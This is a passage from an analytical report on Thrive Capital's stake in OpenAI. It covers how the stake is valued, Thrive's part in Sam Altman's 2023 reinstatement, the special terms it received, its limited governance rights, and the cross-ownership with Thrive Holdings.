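The size of Thrive's stake doesn't help to divide the remainder. Many combinations would fit, because $1 billion bought about 1.2 percent of OpenAI at a valuation of $86 billion and only 0.3 percent at $300 billion. According to MEXC's article, Microsoft's quarterly filings confirm its $13 billion, but the article cites no such confirmation for Thrive. The $3.5 billion is plausible, since it is above the minimum, which leaves out several purchases, but it can't be used to calculate the 2025 amount.

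### Paper gains and cash

One Thrive fund had grown to about $3.7 billion, mostly because of OpenAI and the rocket company SpaceX, according to The Next Web's account of Kushner's August 2026 investor letter. Almost all of that gain was unrealized, meaning it was based on the estimated value of shares Thrive had not yet sold.

InternetUA reported that, according to the letter, Thrive's funds had together returned 33 percent a year after fees. Such rates usually include the estimated value of unsold holdings, so they are a poor measure of the cash investors have received. Over the previous 12 months, Thrive had returned more than $1 billion to its investors from all its holdings combined. Even if $1 billion had come entirely from OpenAI shares, it would equal only about 6 percent of the value of the stake shown in the April cap table.

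The Next Web reported that Thrive was also selling part of its OpenAI stake, but didn't give a size or a price. The sale partly answers a large investor in venture funds who complained to the Financial Times in 2024 that Thrive was creating "very expensive inventory" without selling its older holdings. Because of the sale, the 1.98 percent figure from April, whether or not it was accurate then, is probably too high now.

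Most of any profit will go to the investors in Thrive's funds and vehicles. Venture firms typically take 20 percent of the gain when they sell, plus an annual fee of 2 percent, according to the Financial Times. At 20 percent, Thrive's share of a $13.4 billion gain, based on the cap table's figures, would be about $2.7 billion, though its actual terms may differ.

OpenAI's valuation has risen again since the letter, though by less than the company wanted. In September investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). By late October the valuation had come down to $1.25 trillion, in a round that Dina (2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*) described as a bridge to a stock market listing.

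Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reported that the first $11 billion arrived in early November. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing CNBC, put the total at $15 billion by November 12. 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based on unnamed sources, put the round's expected maximum at $20 billion, down from an original target of at least $30 billion, and linked the cut to a sell-off in AI stocks. OpenAI declined to comment.

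If the April cap table was right and Thrive had sold nothing, its stake would be worth about $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors accepted that valuation for at most $20 billion of new shares, less than Thrive's stake alone, so it is a weak guide to what Thrive would get if it tried to sell all its shares.

A stock market listing would give Thrive a much larger market to sell into, but OpenAI has postponed its offering. The delay will probably also hold back the most likely source of an official shareholder list, the confidential registration document, which normally becomes public only when a company is about to market its shares. Even then, the list might omit Thrive, whose stake of about 2 percent is well below the 5 percent threshold for disclosure.

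## How close Thrive is to Sam Altman, and what it gained

Favors like the discount Thrive got in December 2025 lead people to call the firm "Altman-aligned". The label has some basis, because Thrive helped bring Altman back after OpenAI's board fired him in 2023, and OpenAI later gave the firm a right that no other investor is known to have received. But Thrive has no known board seat or special vote at OpenAI, and helping Altman also protected its own investment.

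### November 2023

According to the Fortune cover story *The rise of Joshua Kushner* (Shontell, 2023), Kushner and Altman met around 2011, when Kushner was starting Thrive and Altman was advising founders at the startup accelerator Y Combinator. In March 2022 they went for a walk at a conference in Arizona. Altman listed the reasons OpenAI might fail, and Kushner told him he wanted to invest "in a very meaningful way".

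Thrive's tender offer for employees' shares was still pending on November 17, 2023, when the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid". Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, phoned Kushner within an hour of hearing the news. Lightcap expected him to be panicked, but told Shontell that Kushner asked how he and the company were doing and how he could help. The two spoke around the clock for the next five days.

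Thrive was also trying to get Altman reinstated, along with Microsoft and the investment firm Tiger Global, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mollman (2023) in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return*. Thrive had not yet wired the money for the employees' shares, and it had told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what Thrive did next, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Investors Press Company's Board To Bring Back Sam Altman As CEO*. Employees who hoped to sell therefore also had a financial reason to want him back.

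Stern gives Thrive the largest role. Kushner told him that "we just immediately went to war", and Stern writes that Thrive's partners kept a video call open for five days. By his account, Thrive leaned on other investors, used its contacts at Microsoft, influenced press coverage and prepared class action lawsuits. However, Kushner refused to discuss the details, and Stern relied mainly on public sources and hedged much of this with "reportedly" and "it seems". Fortune (2023) separately reported that investors were considering a lawsuit and that several firms would probably contribute to it, though it did not say that Thrive would.

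Tiger Global had joined the campaign for Altman's return, and Microsoft was open to it if the board resigned and OpenAI changed its governance, BNN Bloomberg reported. Stern therefore goes too far in calling Thrive the only significant outside investor with an incentive to want Altman back.

Thrive had an obvious financial motive. Altman was about to join Microsoft, and Beltran (2023) wrote that OpenAI might become worthless if he did. Microsoft could hire Altman and his colleagues, but Thrive owned a stake only in OpenAI.

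According to Stern, Thrive had committed around $700 million, including $400 million of a $500 million tender offer. Thrive still held the tender money, so it mainly risked losing outright its much smaller first stake. If Thrive later bought the full $400 million, the minimum for its total investment since 2023 rises to between $2.7 billion and $2.8 billion.

Both a loyal friend and an investor who cared only about returns would have fought for Altman that week. Distinguishing the two motives would require a case in which supporting Altman was bad for the value of Thrive's shares, and no such case is publicly known. Lightcap's story is consistent with either motive, since an investor who wants to hold a company together has good reason to be calm and kind to the person running it.

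### What the two men say about each other

Altman told Shontell in 2023 that Kushner "invests in a style that is close to what I do myself" and that he felt "a lot of camaraderie with that". Two years later he told Stern that Kushner had put his life on hold during the crisis and not left his hotel room for 72 hours.

Another of Altman's stories better illustrates how he and Kushner work together. OpenAI was trying to recruit someone who worried that the company would have no support for future tender offers, which would leave employees with shares they couldn't sell. Altman texted Kushner at 2 a.m. New York time. Kushner talked to the candidate for 90 minutes, and the candidate took the job. Thrive helped Altman here because it was a likely buyer of employees' shares, which made OpenAI's pay offers more credible.

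Kushner has described his investment as a bet on Altman personally. At a Fortune conference in November 2024, he said success in technology is "so driven by the person who's running those businesses" (Royle, 2026, *Billionaire Joshua Kushner just bought the Lakers for $12.5 billion*). He also compared OpenAI to Fifth Avenue, meaning something an owner keeps for decades.

Kushner sounded more guarded in an interview covered in Business Insider's *Josh Kushner uses 'Lord of the Rings'*. He said that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company "have the Ring", and that everyone would do whatever they could to take it. Asked whether power corrupts, he said yes but didn't say whom he had in mind.

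These are public compliments between a chief executive who needs capital and an investor who wants access to the next deal. They are good evidence that the two men get along, but only weak evidence of what either would do if their interests conflicted.

### Special terms and ordinary ones

The clearest favor was a 2024 option to invest another $1 billion at that year's price. Xu reported for BTW Media, before the round closed, that Thrive could use the option only if OpenAI reached a revenue target. That condition would have mattered little to Thrive, which would have been unlikely to want more shares at the old price if the business had stalled. Stern doesn't mention a target, so the final contract may not have included one.

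Stern presents the option as something Kushner won by proving himself in the crisis, and quotes a rival investor who called it "probably a masterstroke". The order of events suggests a reward, but Thrive was also leading that year's round, and companies sometimes give lead investors something extra.

The 2025 round supports the second explanation. SoftBank led it, and Thrive paid the same price as everyone else, according to the correction in Muppidi, in *OpenAI’s User Targets; General Catalyst’s Bigger Seed Bet*. Thrive thus got a special right when it led a round and ordinary terms when it followed, which is what one would expect if OpenAI was paying for a service. Friendship alone would not explain the difference. (Thrive did still hold its option in the spring of 2025, so it had less need to ask for a discount.)

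The purchase of December 2025 is harder to explain as payment for leading a round. Chernova reported that Thrive paid about a third of the price OpenAI was then seeking from others, and Thrive is not known to have done anything in return that month. No public report gives the date on which OpenAI agreed to the price. The deal's resemblance to a call option suggests that OpenAI agreed earlier in the year, in which case it was only keeping a bargain. If it set the price in December, it sold shares cheaply to a friendly investor at the expense of its other owners, which would be the best evidence of favoritism in the relationship.

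### Thrive's rights at OpenAI

Thrive is not known to have ever had a board seat, an observer seat or special voting rights at OpenAI. Even an observer seat would have given it early information, because observers attend board meetings, although they can't vote.

Shortly after Altman's return, Efrati, Lessin and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Isn’t Expected to Offer Microsoft, Other Investors a Board Seat* that the new board did not plan to include representatives of outside investors, including Thrive, though their source warned that this could change. Microsoft later obtained an observer seat and gave it up, but nobody has reported one for Thrive. OpenAI's page on its structure lists Altman as a director, but nobody from Thrive. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, would be a non-voting observer on the business's board in his capacity as a Foundation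 director.

Stern's profile reports that GitHub asked Thrive to be a board observer after Thrive built a stake of about 10 percent. Stern had unusual access to the firm and described its influence at OpenAI at length, so he would probably have mentioned a similar role at OpenAI if Thrive had one. But OpenAI has not published its contracts with investors, and Thrive may have lesser rights, such as access to financial information.

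Under an agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N. Delaware's attorney general secured the same commitment, according to Delaware News (2025).

Other shareholders can act against a director only through a removal vote, which requires two-thirds of shareholders' votes. They can remove no more than a third of the board this way in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by critics of the original restructuring plan that describes both rules. If votes follow share ownership and the Foundation votes the 26 percent it received in the recapitalization against a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support it.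 If Microsoft also objects, the vote fails. Thrive's roughly 2 percent would rarely change the result. Shareholders also cannot choose the replacement.

Not For Private Gain also questions how independent the Foundation's control is, because nearly all its directors, including Altman, sit on the board of the business too. Thrive's access to Altman may therefore be worth more than its vote, although he is one director among several.

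Investors had even fewer rights in 2023. During the crisis, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine wrote, "The board has all the governance rights, and the investors have none", and added, "But they have the money" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Thrive had no vote but still helped to overturn a board decision, so its formal rights understate what it could do then.

Thrive's influence depended on its share of the money OpenAI was waiting for. By Stern's figures, Thrive was to supply 80 percent of the 2023 tender. In the 2025 round, it was one of many co-investors. The round was oversubscribed, so OpenAI could have found another investor if Thrive had threatened to withhold its money.

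### OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings

OpenAI (2025) announced on December 1 that it was also taking a stake in Thrive Holdings, which Thrive Capital set up in 2025. Thrive Holdings buys accounting firms and IT service companies and uses AI to change how they work. OpenAI said it would place research, product and engineering teams inside these companies, but did not disclose the size of its stake.

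OpenAI supplies Thrive Holdings with a dedicated research team and other resources, instead of cash, in exchange for its shares, according to *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings in latest enterprise AI push* (Lamba and Hu, 2025). The joint work includes reinforcement learning, which here means training AI models on feedback from experts such as accountants. Thrive Holdings owns the resulting products and intellectual property, while OpenAI learns how its models perform in real businesses.

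In August 2026 Thrive Holdings raised more than $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Josh Kushner raised $2bn to buy the companies AI is coming for*). SoftBank, Altimeter and D1 Capital Partners led the round. Thrive Holdings had previously relied on about $1 billion in commitments from Thrive Capital's institutional investors.

Thrive Capital owns shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI now owns shares in Thrive Holdings, which Kushner also runs. SoftBank and Altimeter have invested in both OpenAI and Thrive Holdings.

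Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025) counted the arrangement among a growing number of circular deals between OpenAI and its backers. The usual worry is that companies that own parts of each other can make one another look more successful than outside demand justifies. For example, if an accounting firm owned by Thrive Holdings buys OpenAI software that an unrelated firm might not buy, OpenAI's revenue rises, which supports the value of Thrive Capital's shares in OpenAI.

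The companies answer that the deal speeds up the use of AI. Lightcap, who had called Kushner first in 2023, described it as a model for how other businesses could work with OpenAI. Anuj Mehndiratta, the Thrive partner who oversees Thrive Holdings, told Lamba and Hu that off-the-shelf AI had not been good enough for specialized work and that ownership gave OpenAI a reason to help build the best products. He also said Thrive could still use other companies' models.

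This is a reasonable case for working together, and paying in shares gives OpenAI a reason to send good people. The deal is too small to affect OpenAI's valuation much, because all of Thrive Holdings is worth about 1.4 percent of what investors said OpenAI was worth in March 2026. It may distort Thrive Holdings' valuation more, because OpenAI's name and engineers could raise the price that investors pay. Better evidence of results would help answer that concern. Thrive says its tax software has processed more than 7,000 returns with 98 percent accuracy, but Dina points out that nobody has audited Thrive's figures and that the company hasn't explained what counts as an error.

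Thrive bought OpenAI shares cheaply in the same month as this deal. No public report links the two, and the timing alone doesn't show that one was payment for the other.

### Thrive's other interests

In 2026 Thrive told its investors that it was selling part of its OpenAI stake, according to The Next Web. The sale fits poorly with Kushner's Fifth Avenue comparison, since an investor devoted to Altman would presumably keep its shares. But it doesn't necessarily mean that Kushner has lost faith in Altman, because venture funds eventually have to return cash and OpenAI had become a very large part of Thrive's gains.

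In the same week, Thrive disclosed that it had bought about $215 million of Amazon shares. Stanciuc (2026), in *Joshua Kushner's Thrive Capital Discloses $215 Million Amazon Stake*, suggested that Thrive was exchanging shares it could not easily sell for shares it could, since Amazon owns almost 5 percent of OpenAI. Any such exchange would have been small. At OpenAI's March valuation, Amazon's holding was worth about $43 billion, while Amazon as a whole had a market value of $3 trillion, so Thrive's purchase contained only about $3 million worth of OpenAI. Amazon also owns part of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, but for the same reason the purchase is weak evidence of Thrive's loyalty to either company.

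SpaceX is a more substantial conflict. It is one of Thrive's most valuable holdings, and since February 2026 it has owned xAI, which makes the rival chatbot Grok. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also sued OpenAI. But The Next Web calls SpaceX an early investment, so Thrive probably got its stake in xAI through the merger rather than by choosing to back a competitor.

In March 2025, the month OpenAI announced its deal with SoftBank, Thrive anchored a $600 million round for Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Isomorphic's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also ran Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Hassabis told Stern that Thrive finds a leader in a field and backs "that leader to the hilt". Altman describes Kushner's support for him in similar terms.
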